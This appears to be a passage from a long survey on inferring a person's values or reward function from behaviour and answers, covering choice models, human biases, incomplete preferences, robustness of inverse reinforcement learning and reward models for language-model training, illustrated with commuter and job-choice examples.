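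Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the first degenerate pair runs as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone doesn't help either, since no reward function is simpler than zero everywhere. The same is true of limiting the choice model alone, since "take the highest immediate reward" is about as simple as a choice model can be. Requiring the choice model and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a combination that uses the first pair in some states and the second in the rest, with the split adjusted until the two complexities match.

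### Separating what someone believes from what she wants

A choice model also has to include the person's beliefs, since people act on what they think will happen. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difficulty with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and only two particular cards in Bob's hand could beat it. He is very unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet.

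She may want money and expect to win, judging by the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and expect to lose, judging by his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and she is rational under either one, given the estimate of his cards that goes with it.

An observer who could read Alice's mind as a program might be able to tell whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. This evidence would go beyond behaviour, but it would help only if the observer knew that the variable labelled "chance of winning" really stood for that, and no one has such labels for the human brain.

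Most people would settle the matter by watching Alice play a hand after seeing Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this works in practice, but say it works because the observer already assumes a great deal about people, such as that a person who has seen the cards knows who will win and acts accordingly.

Mistaken beliefs can also make behaviour more informative. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example of a person near a hole, with two rewards of different sizes on offer. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer can't learn their relative sizes from her choice. An optimist risks falling in and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one it is. But an observer who assumed the optimist was rational would misinterpret the same step, and might conclude that she didn't mind falling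 in.

### Learning how people err from cases with known goals

One way around Theorem 1 is to start with people whose goals are known. An observer can watch what they do, learn how their behaviour departs from their goals, and use that knowledge to interpret others. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. One of their two algorithms trains a neural network to imitate planning by predicting people's policies from their known reward functions. Given a new person's policy, the algorithm then adjusts a candidate reward function until the network predicts that policy. The other algorithm needs no known rewards but relies on people being close to optimal. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues found the approach hard in practice.

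In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the choice model and learn to predict reward directly from behaviour. Each task in their training data includes recorded behaviour and a sample of situations with their rewards. One network turns the behaviour into a summary of the task, and a second uses that summary to predict the reward for a given situation. They train both networks to reduce the squared error of the prediction.

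They tested it on a simulated robot arm, with demonstrations that would be useless to other methods. In one set, the hand only gestured towards where an object should go. They scored each method by how close the object came to its goal, with 1 for reaching it and 0 for getting no closer than at the start. Their method scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for training with the true reward function and about 0 for three standard methods of learning from demonstrations.

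In another set, the hand drew a circle around a wrong location that depended on the right one. With 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled situations for each, their method scored 0.93 at moving the hand to the goal, compared with 0.96 for the true reward function. The standard methods left the hand further from the goal than it started. With only 80 tasks and 100 situations for each, their method's score fell to 0.50.

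Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough training data the predicted reward approaches the average reward among cases with the same behaviour. Planning with this prediction earns the highest expected return possible given the behaviour. They assume, among other things, that the networks are flexible enough and that new people come from the same population as the training cases.

But an average does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose that among people who take the train every day, 70 per cent value it 1 above the car and 30 per cent value it 1 below. An adviser using the method would estimate that a new daily train passenger values the train 0.4 above the car. More training cases would make this estimate more precise but would not show which group the passenger belongs to.

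This approach lets evidence narrow the set without an assumed choice model, but only if the evidence includes rewards that someone already knows. Schwarzer and colleagues expect that for most complex tasks no one will be able to compute the true reward. They suggest using people's own labels, or estimates from speech and facial expressions, but each of these needs its own account of how the labels or expressions relate to what people want. An experimenter can also set a known goal by paying volunteers to reach a target, but the volunteers' mistakes in the laboratory may differ from the ones they make when choosing a job or a treatment. The experiments by Schwarzer and colleagues don't address this, because every demonstrator was a program.

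### Modelling particular biases and stating assumptions openly

Another response is to model biases that psychologists have already measured. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person who can be wrong about the world and can discount hyperbolically, so that she makes plans and later abandons them. She holds probabilistic beliefs and updates them as she learns. The observer infers her preferences from her sequence of choices.

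In one example, a person takes a route past a donut shop without foreseeing that she will want to stop when she gets close. An observer using the softmax model would attribute each stop to chance or to a liking for donuts, and after many stops only the liking would be plausible. If the model includes hyperbolic discounting, the observer can also consider that she meant to go somewhere else.

Other researchers have modelled attitudes to risk, limited planning and mistaken beliefs about how the environment works. Schwarzer and colleagues object that real people show all of these at once, along with other traits that no one has yet modelled. Each trait added to a model also enlarges the set of pairs of reward function and decision process that fit the behaviour. Once impatience is included, for example, a stop at the shop may come from impatience or from a taste for donuts.

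A more ambitious approach would explain every bias as the best use of limited mental resources in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this seems extremely difficult, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution, an assumption they reject.

Armstrong and Mindermann recommend looking for normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward function or the choice model that no observation could establish, such as a view about what counts as a mistake. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. An alternative explanation is that people know their own goals and mistakes and generalise from them. Each person would then be a labelled example of the kind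 that Schwarzer and colleagues need, though people's reports about themselves change with the order of the questions.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples of such assumptions: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and the anger is a bad thing; moral values matter more than tastes; and a person's unconscious prejudices and fears don't belong among her values. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be too long to write by hand, and expect developers to try some assumptions, see what a system does, and revise them.

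They also warn against learning people's biases first and working out their values afterwards. In their simulation, a recommendation system picks one of 1,000 videos each day for a user, who is more likely to finish a video if it matches her preferences or exploits her weaknesses. A system that knew both got users to finish about 77 per cent of its videos, but left them 2.4 points a day worse off than if they had done something else. One that always chose the video the user would like best got users to finish only 46 per cent, but left them about 3 points better off. The figures depend on the made-up users, but they illustrate that an accurate model of people's choices is also useful for exploiting them.

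Stating an assumption openly does not make it true, but it lets other people dispute it. It also shows which conclusions depend on it.

### Whether evidence can refute a choice model

Some assumptions about how people choose make predictions that can fail, but the usual assumptions can hardly be disproved in a single environment. The assumption that a person always takes the best option fits any record of behavior if constant reward functions are allowed. Without those functions, it conflicts with most real records, because the best policy normally takes one action in each state and people vary what they do in the same state.

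The softmax model avoids this conflict. The reward function that van der Laan and colleagues found, the logarithm of the choice probabilities, fits any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds that if the person does not choose this way, the recovered reward function is still well defined but may not be her own. A commuter who picked her transport by rolling a ten-sided die, with six numbers for the train, three for the bus and one for the car, would have the same record as the second commuter, and the softmax model would infer a reward function with preferences she doesn't have.

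With two environments the model can fail, because the formula that Cao and colleagues derived has to give the same reward in both. At a noise level of 1, this means that for every state and action

ln π₁(a|s) + w(s) − γ × (average of w(s′)) = ln π₂(a|s) + w̃(s) − γ × (average of w̃(s′)),

where π₁ and π₂ are her policies, w and w̃ are free numbers for each state, and each average uses the dynamics of its own environment. Of the 40 equations for 10 states and 4 actions, at least 21 are predictions that could turn out false, because adding the same constant to all 20 free numbers changes nothing.

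The model predicts that the second commuter will take the bus on 75 per cent of days without trains. If she takes it on only 60 per cent of those days, no reward function fits both records, so the admissible set is empty. This shortfall would take about 33 strike days to reach two standard errors, so a short strike would not refute the model.

An empty set shows that at least one assumption is false but not which one, so an observer can usually keep the assumption she likes best by giving up another. If the commuter is less careful on strike days, a noise level of 2.7 on those days accounts for the 60 per cent, and her rewards are unchanged. If the buses are more crowded during a strike, the bus is worth only 0.41 more than the car, compared with 1.10 normally. If the commuter sometimes doesn't know that the buses are running, her choices on strike days reveal little about her rewards.

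Passing the test is less conclusive than failing it. Reversing the signs of both the choice model and the reward function gives the same behaviour in every environment, so no number of environments can distinguish the original pair from the reversed one. More plausible errors can also pass the test. Suppose a softmax demonstrator values outcome x at 2 and outcome y at 0, but reacts to changes in probability only half as much as she should. When x becomes 90 per cent likely, she thinks its probability is 70 per cent, and when it becomes 10 per cent likely, she thinks its probability is 30 per cent. The observer assumes that she knows the true probabilities.

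| Chance of x | Her estimate | What the action is worth to her | How often she takes it over an option worth 0 | Worth if x = 1.5 and y = 0.5, at the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 30 per cent | 0.6 | 65 per cent | 0.6 |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 1.0 | 73 per cent | 1.0 |
| 90 per cent | 70 per cent | 1.4 | 80 per cent | 1.4 |

The rewards 1.5 and 0.5 fit all three records exactly, and would fit at every other probability as long as she misjudged it in the same way. The observer is left with a single reward function, which is wrong. When x is 90 per cent likely, the action is really worth 1.8 to her, but an adviser who relied on the fitted rewards would value it at 1.4 and steer her to an alternative worth 1.6. The observer would discover the mistake only by offering her something she could not misjudge, such as x for certain.

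### Harmless errors and harmful ones

No one expects a choice model to be exactly right, so it matters how much a slightly wrong one distorts the inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate give exact conditions under which the standard models are robust to such errors. They call a model robust to an error if every reward function it fits to the person's behaviour agrees with her true reward function, either about which policies are optimal or about the ranking of all policies.

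An observer who uses the Boltzmann-rational version of the softmax model gets the optimal policies right exactly when the person takes every action sometimes and her best actions most often. The relative frequencies of the other actions don't matter, so someone who takes the best route on 40 per cent of mornings and two others on 30 per cent each meets the condition, however much she prefers one of those two to the other.

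Ranking all policies correctly is much harder, because the observer can then be wrong only about the noise level, which changes the size of the estimated gaps between policies but not their order. The true noise level may depend on her reward function, but it must be the same in every state. If she chooses carefully when rested and carelessly when tired, the observer will still find her best policy but may misjudge which of two imperfect ones is better.

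The assumption that she always takes the best option tolerates no error at all.

Even confusing the two versions of the softmax model can give the wrong answer. Suppose driving is worth 8.1 to the commuter who can drive to work or walk to the station. Walking and then boarding the train returns 8, so driving is slightly better. A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator also gets a bonus for varied choices, so she values the walk at 8.28 and takes it on 55 per cent of mornings. An observer who assumed that she was Boltzmann-rational would recommend walking. She would lose only 0.1 by following that advice, but a yes-or-no definition of robustness does not measure the size of the loss.

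Skalse and Abate therefore also measure the size of errors, on a scale where two reward functions are 0 apart if they rank all policies the same way and 1 apart if they are opposites. An arbitrarily small error in the assumed dynamics or discount factor can put the inferred reward function 0.5 or more away from the true one, which makes the two almost unrelated. They find this surprising for the discount factor, which reinforcement learning researchers often choose rather arbitrarily.

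The original rewards of the same commuter, with driving worth 7, show how this happens. Let her be Boltzmann-rational with a discount factor of 0.9, so that her choices show walking and then boarding to be worth 1 more than driving. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 will accept any rewards for which

walking − driving + 0.89 × boarding = 1.

One solution gives boarding a reward of −200 and makes walking worth 179 more than driving. At her real discount factor of 0.9, the walk and the train together are worth 1 less than driving, so the observer's advice would be wrong. The error in the comparison is 0.01 times the reward for boarding. If the observer can assume this reward lies between −20 and 20, the walk and the train together are worth between 0.8 and 1.2 more than driving, and the advice is right. As with small changes in the dynamics, a modest limit on the size of the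 rewards removes most of the risk of wrong advice.

Skalse and Abate's result about small errors in the observed policy needs a similar qualification. They prove that a choice model is robust to such errors only if very different reward functions always lead to clearly different behaviour, and that no continuous choice model meets this condition. Someone who values the train 0.01 above the bus takes the train on 50.25 per cent of the days when she chooses between them, and someone with the opposite preference takes it on 49.75 per cent. Their reward functions are as far apart as possible on the scale, because the scale ignores the size of rewards. An observer would need about 160,000 days to tell either of them from a person who is indifferent, but bad advice would lower their reward by only 0.01 a day. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof shows a problem only for people who hardly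 care about anything, and that such people are unlikely.

These theorems describe the worst case. In experiments with many models of human bias, Chan and colleagues found that a wrong choice model can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but that the errors shrink as the model gets closer to the truth.

### When more evidence confirms the wrong answer

A wrong choice model can exclude the true reward function very early, and further evidence then makes the observer more confident in a false one. Suppose that the second commuter goes to the station out of habit on half of all mornings, and on the other half chooses as a softmax demonstrator with a noise level of 1. She takes the train on 60 per cent of mornings overall, so she takes it on only 20 per cent of the mornings when she chooses. On those mornings she takes the bus 60 per cent of the time and the car 20 per cent. The bus is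 therefore worth ln 3 ≈ 1.10 more to her than the train, and the train is worth the same as the car.

An observer who leaves out the habit infers that the train is worth 0.69 more than the bus. After 100 days, the plausible range for this gap excludes the true value of −1.10, and more days only narrow the range around 0.69. An adviser relying on this estimate would recommend the train to someone who would be better off on the bus. A form with one answer already ticked can mislead an observer in the same way.

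A bus strike would reveal the mistake, because the softmax model predicts that she will take the train on 86 per cent of those days, but she takes it on 75 per cent. A train strike would not reveal it, because with her train habit blocked she takes the bus three times as often as the car, as the model predicts.

The observer could instead allow for a habit of unknown strength. The table gives three of the strengths that fit her ordinary record.

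| Mornings on habit | Train minus bus | Bus minus car | Train's share during a bus strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 1.10 | 86 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 0 | 1.10 | 83 per cent |
| 50 per cent | −1.10 | 1.10 | 75 per cent |

Allowing for the habit enlarges the admissible set, so it is again unsettled whether the train or the bus is worth more. The bus is still worth 1.10 more than the car however strong the habit is, so an adviser can safely recommend it over the car. Evidence from a bus strike would determine the strength of the habit, and therefore the gap between the train and the bus.

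Armstrong and Mindermann hope for something like this, where an observer makes a few weak assumptions and infers the rest from enough data. The result still depends on which habits the observer is prepared to consider. If the commuter might also take the bus out of habit, the observer would again not know whether the commuter prefers the bus to the car, and would need at least a train strike as well as a bus strike to find out.

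## The view that a person's values are themselves a set

Some economists and philosophers hold that a person may have no ranking of some options. They reject the assumption, shared by the views so far, that a person has one true reward function even if no evidence can identify it. If they are right, an observer with perfect evidence and the right choice model would still end up with a set of reward functions, because no single function describes what the person values.

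Completeness is the assumption that a person can compare any two options, either preferring one or finding them equally good. It is one of the axioms from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern calling it "very dubious" whether the axiom is a suitable idealisation. The paper also quotes Robert Aumann, who thought that all the axioms fail as descriptions of people, but that only completeness is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning as a standard for how people ought to choose. Aumann developed a utility theory without the axiom in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962).

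### Preferences with gaps

Suppose a woman has job offers in a city, a village and a suburb, and the city employer might add £500 a year. She judges the jobs by two reward functions, A for her career and B for a quiet life, and considers one job better than another only if it scores higher on both.

| Job | Reward under A | Reward under B |
|---|---|---|
| City | 1 | 0 |
| City, with £500 more | 1.1 | 0.1 |
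| Village | 0 | 1 |
| Suburb | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both functions rank the better-paid city job above the other city job, but they order every other pair differently, so she has no ranking of those pairs. She can still rank some gambles. A coin toss between the lower-paid city job and the village job is worth 0.5 under both functions, and the suburban job is worth less than that under both. She therefore prefers the coin toss to the suburban job, although she does not prefer either job in the coin toss to the suburban job.

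Aumann looked for a single reward function that respects all the preferences a person does have. The average of A and B is one such function. No job she could choose is better, by her own standards, than the one the average ranks first. But Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that such a function only extends her preferences to a complete ranking and doesn't characterise them. The average ranks the better-paid city job above the village job, though she has no view on which is better. An observer who had only the average couldn't tell which comparisons she leaves open.

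Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set of reward functions. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, states their result and extends it. Write p ≿ q if a person finds the gamble p at least as good as the gamble q. When there are finitely many outcomes, her preferences meet the three conditions below if and only if there is a set U of reward functions such that

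p ≿ q exactly when p has at least as high an expected reward as q under every function in U.

- Every gamble is at least as good as itself, and if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
- Mixing p and q with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change how they compare (independence).
- If every gamble in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the same is true of the gambles that the two sequences approach (continuity).

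The proof is geometric. Independence means that her view of p and q depends only on the direction of the change in probabilities from q to p. If she accepts two changes, she accepts their sum and any positive multiple of either, so the changes she accepts form a convex cone. Continuity makes this cone closed, and every closed convex cone is an intersection of half-spaces. Each half-space contains the changes that one reward function does not count as a loss, and U is the set of these functions. If her preferences are complete and she does not find everything equally good, the cone is itself a half-space and one function is enough. Leonetti proves that the result still holds for countably many outcomes but can fail for uncountably many.

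Suppose we multiply the functions in U by any positive numbers, add any constants, and take all weighted averages and limits of the results. Another set represents the same preferences as U if and only if this procedure turns it into the same larger set. Amin and Singh found that no experiment can detect a change of scale or an added constant in a single reward function. In U, each function can be rescaled separately. If we replace A by 10 × A, none of the woman's preferences change, but the average of the two functions now puts the lower-paid city job far above the village job. No record of her preferences could therefore show how much weight she gives to her career relative to a quiet life.

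### Telling a gap from a tie

Even if the woman can't choose between the lower-paid city job and the village job, she may not find them equally good. Philosophers test this by slightly improving one job. If she found the two equally good, an extra £500 would make her prefer the city job, so if she still can't choose, she did not find them equally good.

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, give an example of a choice record with this pattern. With the jobs, this would mean that the woman takes the village job over either city job half the time, but always takes the better-paid city job over the other one. No complete ranking fits this record if she varies her choices only between options she finds equally good. The softmax model doesn't fit either, because the two even splits would make all three jobs equally good, and she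 would then take the lower-paid city job over the better-paid one half the time.

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, base a theory of choice on this difference. The usual consistency axiom applies when a person accepts some options from a menu that also contains x. She must accept x too if she has elsewhere accepted it when at least one of those options was available. Eliaz and Ok require this only if, for each of those options, she has elsewhere accepted x when that option was available.

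The woman accepts either the better-paid city job or the village job when she is offered both along with the lower-paid city job. This breaks the usual axiom, because she has elsewhere accepted the lower-paid city job when the village job was available. She satisfies the weaker axiom, because she never accepts the lower-paid city job when the better-paid one is available. Her choices also show a gap, because if the village job and the better-paid city job were equally good to her, she would treat them alike when the alternative is the lower-paid city job, and she doesn't.

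However, the same pattern can have other causes. She may have a complete ranking but fail to notice small differences. Suppose the lower-paid city job is worth 0 to her, the village job 0.75 and the better-paid city job 1.5, and she notices only differences greater than 1. She would then always choose the better-paid city job over the lower-paid one, but guess whenever the village job is an option. An observer could test this by adding a third city salary. If she notices each rise, the highest-paid and lowest-paid city jobs differ in value by more than 2, so the village job can't be within 1 of both. If she is still undecided between the village job and each of the three city jobs, unnoticed differences can't explain the pattern.

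Her tastes may also change. If she judges by A alone on half the days and by B alone on the other half, her choices match the frequencies in the record exactly, and she has a complete ranking on any given day.

A third possibility is that she doesn't know which job would suit her. Ignorance alone would not produce the pattern, because if she thinks each job equally likely to be the right one and weighs rewards by their probabilities, the two jobs have the same expected reward and the £500 settles the choice. But if she can say only that the city has between a 30 and a 70 per cent chance of suiting her, and she prefers a job only if it does better at every probability in that range, the £500 will usually be too little to settle the choice. Truman Bewley developed a model of this kind in 1986, in which the gaps come from a person's beliefs, not her tastes.

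Ok and Tserenjigmid's test for ties depends only on whether a person ever takes an option, not how often. It would class the second commuter as indifferent between train, bus and car, although she takes the train six times as often as the car. They acknowledge that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for indifference. Davidson and Marschak warned in 1959, in a passage quoted in *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), that treating every inconsistency as a tie "would probably make indifference all-pervasive". Treating every inconsistency as a gap would be the same mistake.

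### Letting people defer or choose several options

Most choice experiments make people pick one option, so they can't record a refusal to rank. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes and colleagues made some subjects choose from every menu and let others defer. A person whose tastes merely change has no reason to defer, because they have a favourite at every moment. A person who finds the options equally good has no reason to defer either.

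Subjects who could defer chose more consistently than those who had to choose. Some subjects departed from the textbook model of rational choice by deferring, not by choosing inconsistently. An incomplete ranking explained the behaviour of most of these subjects better than the textbook model did. The researchers assumed that a person takes an option if she finds it at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers. An incomplete ranking would also explain why forced choices are less consistent. If the woman has to choose, she may take the lower-paid city job over the village job on one day and the village job over the better-paid city job on the next. Since she also prefers the better-paid city job to the lower-paid one, her choices form a cycle. But deferral doesn't prove that a ranking has a gap, because people also defer when nothing on the menu is good enough.

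Other experiments let people choose several options at once. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) offered 138 subjects 50 menus, each with two to four pairs of gift cards worth £20 a pair, and let them select as many pairs as they liked. The experimenter then drew one menu at random. Subjects who had selected everything on it received one of its pairs at random. The others made a final choice, and received less cash if they switched to a pair they had not selected earlier. Subjects therefore had a reason to select everything only if they found all the options equally good.

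When there were two pairs on the menu, subjects selected both 16 per cent of the time. Gerasimou counted how many of each subject's choices he had to discard before a complete ranking, with ties allowed, would fit the rest. On average he discarded 11 of 50. For 100 subjects he discarded 15 or fewer, while the most consistent of 10,000 simulated subjects who chose at random required discarding 25. Of those 100 subjects, 83 had at least one tie in their best-fitting ranking. However, Gerasimou tested only complete rankings, so these numbers don't rule out gaps in subjects' rankings. A subject with no ranking of two pairs might select both and let chance decide, and the analysis would treat this as a tie unless it conflicted with her other choices.

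Bouacida compared the two explanations in an experiment where subjects chose between tasks, received a fixed extra payment for each additional task they selected, and were then given one of the selected tasks at random. Complete rankings explained 40 per cent of the observed choices, and incomplete rankings explained no more. Complete rankings combined with choices that vary with the menu explained 96 per cent. These results count against widespread gaps in people's rankings, at least for small tasks, though the payment may have led subjects to select tasks they liked slightly less. Gift cards and small tasks are also unlikely to set one of a person's deeper values against another, as a choice of career or medical treatment can.

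*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) also found gaps and cycles together in data on choices under uncertainty, which is evidence that the theory of incomplete preferences is too restrictive. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem allows gaps but excludes cycles, because it assumes that if p ≿ q and q ≿ r then p ≿ r. Leonetti proves that a family of sets of reward functions can still represent a person's preferences without this assumption, as long as they satisfy independence and she finds every gamble at least as good as itself. She then finds p at least as good as q exactly when every set in the family contains a function that gives p at least as high an expected reward as q. Theories of this kind allow cycles, but *Ever since Ellsberg* reports that nobody has yet tested a model that combines gaps with cyclic strict preferences in the form that standard theories of risk use.

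### Verdicts that hold in every situation

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define a partial ranking without making any claim about a person's mind. They count x as better than y only if, in every situation that counts, she never chooses y when x is available. A situation consists of the available options and any circumstances that may affect her choice but shouldn't affect an adviser's judgment, such as the order of a list, a preselected option, or when she decides. Hunger is not such a circumstance, because it changes what is good for her.

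This ranking has no cycles if she must choose something from every finite menu. Suppose that x is better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. Offered all three, she could not choose y, since x is available, or z, since y is available, or x, since z is available. She would choose nothing, which contradicts the assumption. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that every other criterion that never overrules her choices ranks fewer pairs of options than theirs.

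A verdict has to hold in every situation, so a new situation can remove a verdict but can't add one about options already being compared. In an example that Bernheim and Rangel base loosely on an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper, a person chooses strawberry jam over any single alternative, including taking nothing, so strawberry jam counts as better than nothing. When she then sees thirty flavours and takes none, that verdict is removed, and no later observation can restore it.

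The commuter in the table has a definite order of preference in each situation, but that order varies across situations. Each row adds a situation to those above it.

| Situation added | Her order in that situation | Verdicts that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mornings | Train, bus, car | Train over bus, train over car, bus over car |
| An app lists the bus first | Bus, train, car | Train over car, bus over car |
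| She decides the evening before | Train, car, bus | Train over car |
| A booking form has the car ticked in advance | Car, train, bus | None |

Bernheim and Rangel prove that when a person has a definite ranking in each situation, the remaining verdicts are exactly those on which all her rankings agree. This is the unanimity rule again, but because Bernheim and Rangel keep records that conflict, new evidence now adds rankings to the set instead of removing them, and a larger set agrees on fewer verdicts.

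How much the disagreement grows depends on how inconsistent the person is. Bernheim and Rangel discuss people like those Ariely and colleagues studied, whose valuations shift with an irrelevant number but are consistent with each other for any given number. Suppose that the extra comfort of a train is worth 10 units to a commuter, multiplied by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 that depends on the number she has just seen. The train is better if its extra cost is below 8 units and worse if it is above 12, and in between there is no verdict. If the factor only varied from 0.99 to 1.01, the range with no verdict would run from 9.9 to 10.1. More observations widen this range only if they reveal a factor higher or lower than any already seen. Bernheim and Rangel prove that as inconsistencies shrink, their verdicts converge to those of ordinary welfare economics.

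### Setting choices aside as mistakes

The observer can recover verdicts only by excluding some situations. Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding those in which a person misperceived her options, and identifying them from evidence other than choices. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. The visitors' behaviour when they notice the traffic shows that they don't prefer to be hit by a car.

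If the commuter never scrolled down the app and thought the bus was her only option, the observer can exclude that situation. The train then counts as better than the bus again, because she ranks it higher in the other three situations. If she also overlooked the tick on the booking form, the train counts as better than the car too.

Not every conflict involves a misperception. When the commuter decides the evening before, she understands her options as well as she does in the morning. Someone might trust the evening choice because temptation is further away, or the morning choice because she then knows how she feels. Bernheim and Rangel write that choice patterns alone can't settle which to trust. She can't settle it by choosing between them either, because that is one more choice situation, and adding it can only remove verdicts. The suggestion to keep only choices that are consistent with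 one another also leaves the question open. Every choice is consistent when taken alone, so the observer still has to decide which group to keep. These decisions are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

### Whether the gaps are real

One reply is that life forces people to choose, and that their choices then amount to a complete ranking. The woman will take one of the jobs or none. A researcher can also use only one way of asking, which *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) reports is common in experimental psychology. But if people lack a ranking, the one they produce under pressure may depend on the way of asking. In 1988, Tversky and colleagues compared two methods for options that differ in two respects. They asked people either to choose directly or to adjust one option until it was as good as the other, and the answers differed systematically.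 An observer who used only one of these methods would see no gap in the ranking.

Another reply is that people hesitate even though their values have no gaps. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) assumes that each person has an underlying reward function and can rank items by their value, but sometimes answers that she is undecided because of other considerations. On this account, indecision is part of the choice model, so an observer who modelled it correctly could still look for a single reward function. Deferrals alone can't refute this account, because a flexible enough choice model can explain any behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.

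People may also form preferences by choosing. Perhaps the woman has no ranking of city and village now, but will come to prefer whichever one she lives in for the next five years. An observer who met her then would be right to infer a single ranking, but no evidence could reveal it today because it does not exist yet. An adviser who steered her towards the city would also shape the values by which she later judged the advice.

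Finally, some gaps may be due to ignorance that evidence would remove. If the woman's indecision comes from not knowing what village life is like, a month there could end it. Giving the person the missing information would test this reply in each case. If the gap closes, it was due to ignorance, unless the experience changed the person's tastes. If it stays open, the person may still lack some other information, so the test can make a gap in their values more plausible but can't prove it.

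### Two readings of the same set

A set of reward functions can represent either an observer's uncertainty about a person's values or the values themselves. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), a paper on programs that learn from people's comparisons, warns against confusing a person's inability to compare two options with a learner's abstaining because it is uncertain. In both cases, one option ranks above another only if every function in the set agrees, but evidence affects the two kinds of set differently.

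Suppose an observer knows that the woman's reward function is w × A + (1 − w) × B for some fixed w between 0 and 1. The lower-paid city job is then worth w to her. If the observer offers her a choice between that job and one that A and B both value at 0.5, her answer shows whether w is above or below 0.5. If each further question halves the remaining range, as in Amin and Singh's procedure, seven questions determine w to within 0.01.

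Now suppose every w between 0.3 and 0.7 belongs to her values. She prefers the city job to a job worth 0.2 and rejects it for one worth 0.8, but does not rank it against a job worth 0.5. If she may decline to answer, the evidence narrows the observer's range for w from 0–1 to 0.3–0.7 and no further. If she must answer, seven questions again give a value of w to within 0.01, but her answers about jobs worth between 0.3 and 0.7 may be random, and asking on another day could give a different value just as precisely.

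The two readings also call for different decisions. An observer who doesn't know w can put a prior on it and choose the job with the highest average reward, but may be wrong. If the set is her values, there is no true w to average over, and the weights would depend on the arbitrary scales of A and B. Amartya Sen argued in 1997 that a person with incomplete preferences may rationally choose any option that no other option beats. She could then take either the city job or the job worth 0.5 without making a mistake. An agent acting for her under the unanimity rule could never move her from one to the other, however much it learned, unless her values changed.

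## Whether asking people narrows the set further than watching them

An observer who let the woman with three job offers decline to choose learned something that forced choices would have hidden. An observer can also ask someone to score a trip, say which of two trips was better, or choose between gambles. The views first differ on whether the answers narrow the admissible set further than watching does. Some of the researchers who proved limits on what behaviour can reveal also proved that answers can exclude reward functions that no amount of behaviour would exclude. But on the view that assumptions narrow the set, answering a question is just another behaviour, and an observer needs a choice model to interpret it.

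The dispute matters in practice because developers teach language models largely through comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward function, called a reward model, to these picks, then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which is the softmax choice model with two options. With a noise level of 1, the log odds that someone picks one option over another equal the first option's reward minus the second's.

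### What unlimited answers would settle

For several kinds of question, Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions would remain admissible if a person gave unlimited answers and the observer knew exactly how she chose them.

Suppose the commuter who can drive to work or walk to the station gives the exact score, or return, of every route. Walking and then taking the train scores 8, walking and then taking a taxi scores 7.1, and driving scores 7. Her original rewards (−1 for the walk, 10 for the train and 9 for the taxi) produce these scores, but so do rewards of 3.5, 5 and 4, which come from potential shaping with a potential of 5 on the platform and 0 at home. By Theorem 3.7, exact scores determine the rewards except for potential shaping with a potential of zero wherever she might start, and except for the rewards of steps that no route reaches.

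Comparisons of whole routes narrow the set almost as much. If her answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the potential at the starting points can be any number, as long as it is the same for all of them (Theorem 3.9). This freedom only adds the same constant to every route's score.

Both kinds of question rule out successor redistribution among the steps she can reach, which watching her cannot do. Watching her could not show whether she minds being late, because she can choose the train but not whether it runs on time. An observer can instead describe a morning when the train was on time and one when it was late, and ask which was better. If both arrivals are worth 10 to her, she will pick each morning half the time. If arriving on time is worth 11 and arriving late 1, the mornings differ in value by 0.9 × 10 = 9, and she will pick the late one about once in 8,000 answers. If she would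 rather be late, she will almost always pick it. Ten answers would be enough to tell these cases apart.

The difference matters when the timetable changes. If the train is late half the time, boarding is still worth 10 to a commuter who doesn't mind being late. Boarding is worth only 6 to a commuter who hates being late, so she should take the taxi, which is worth 9.

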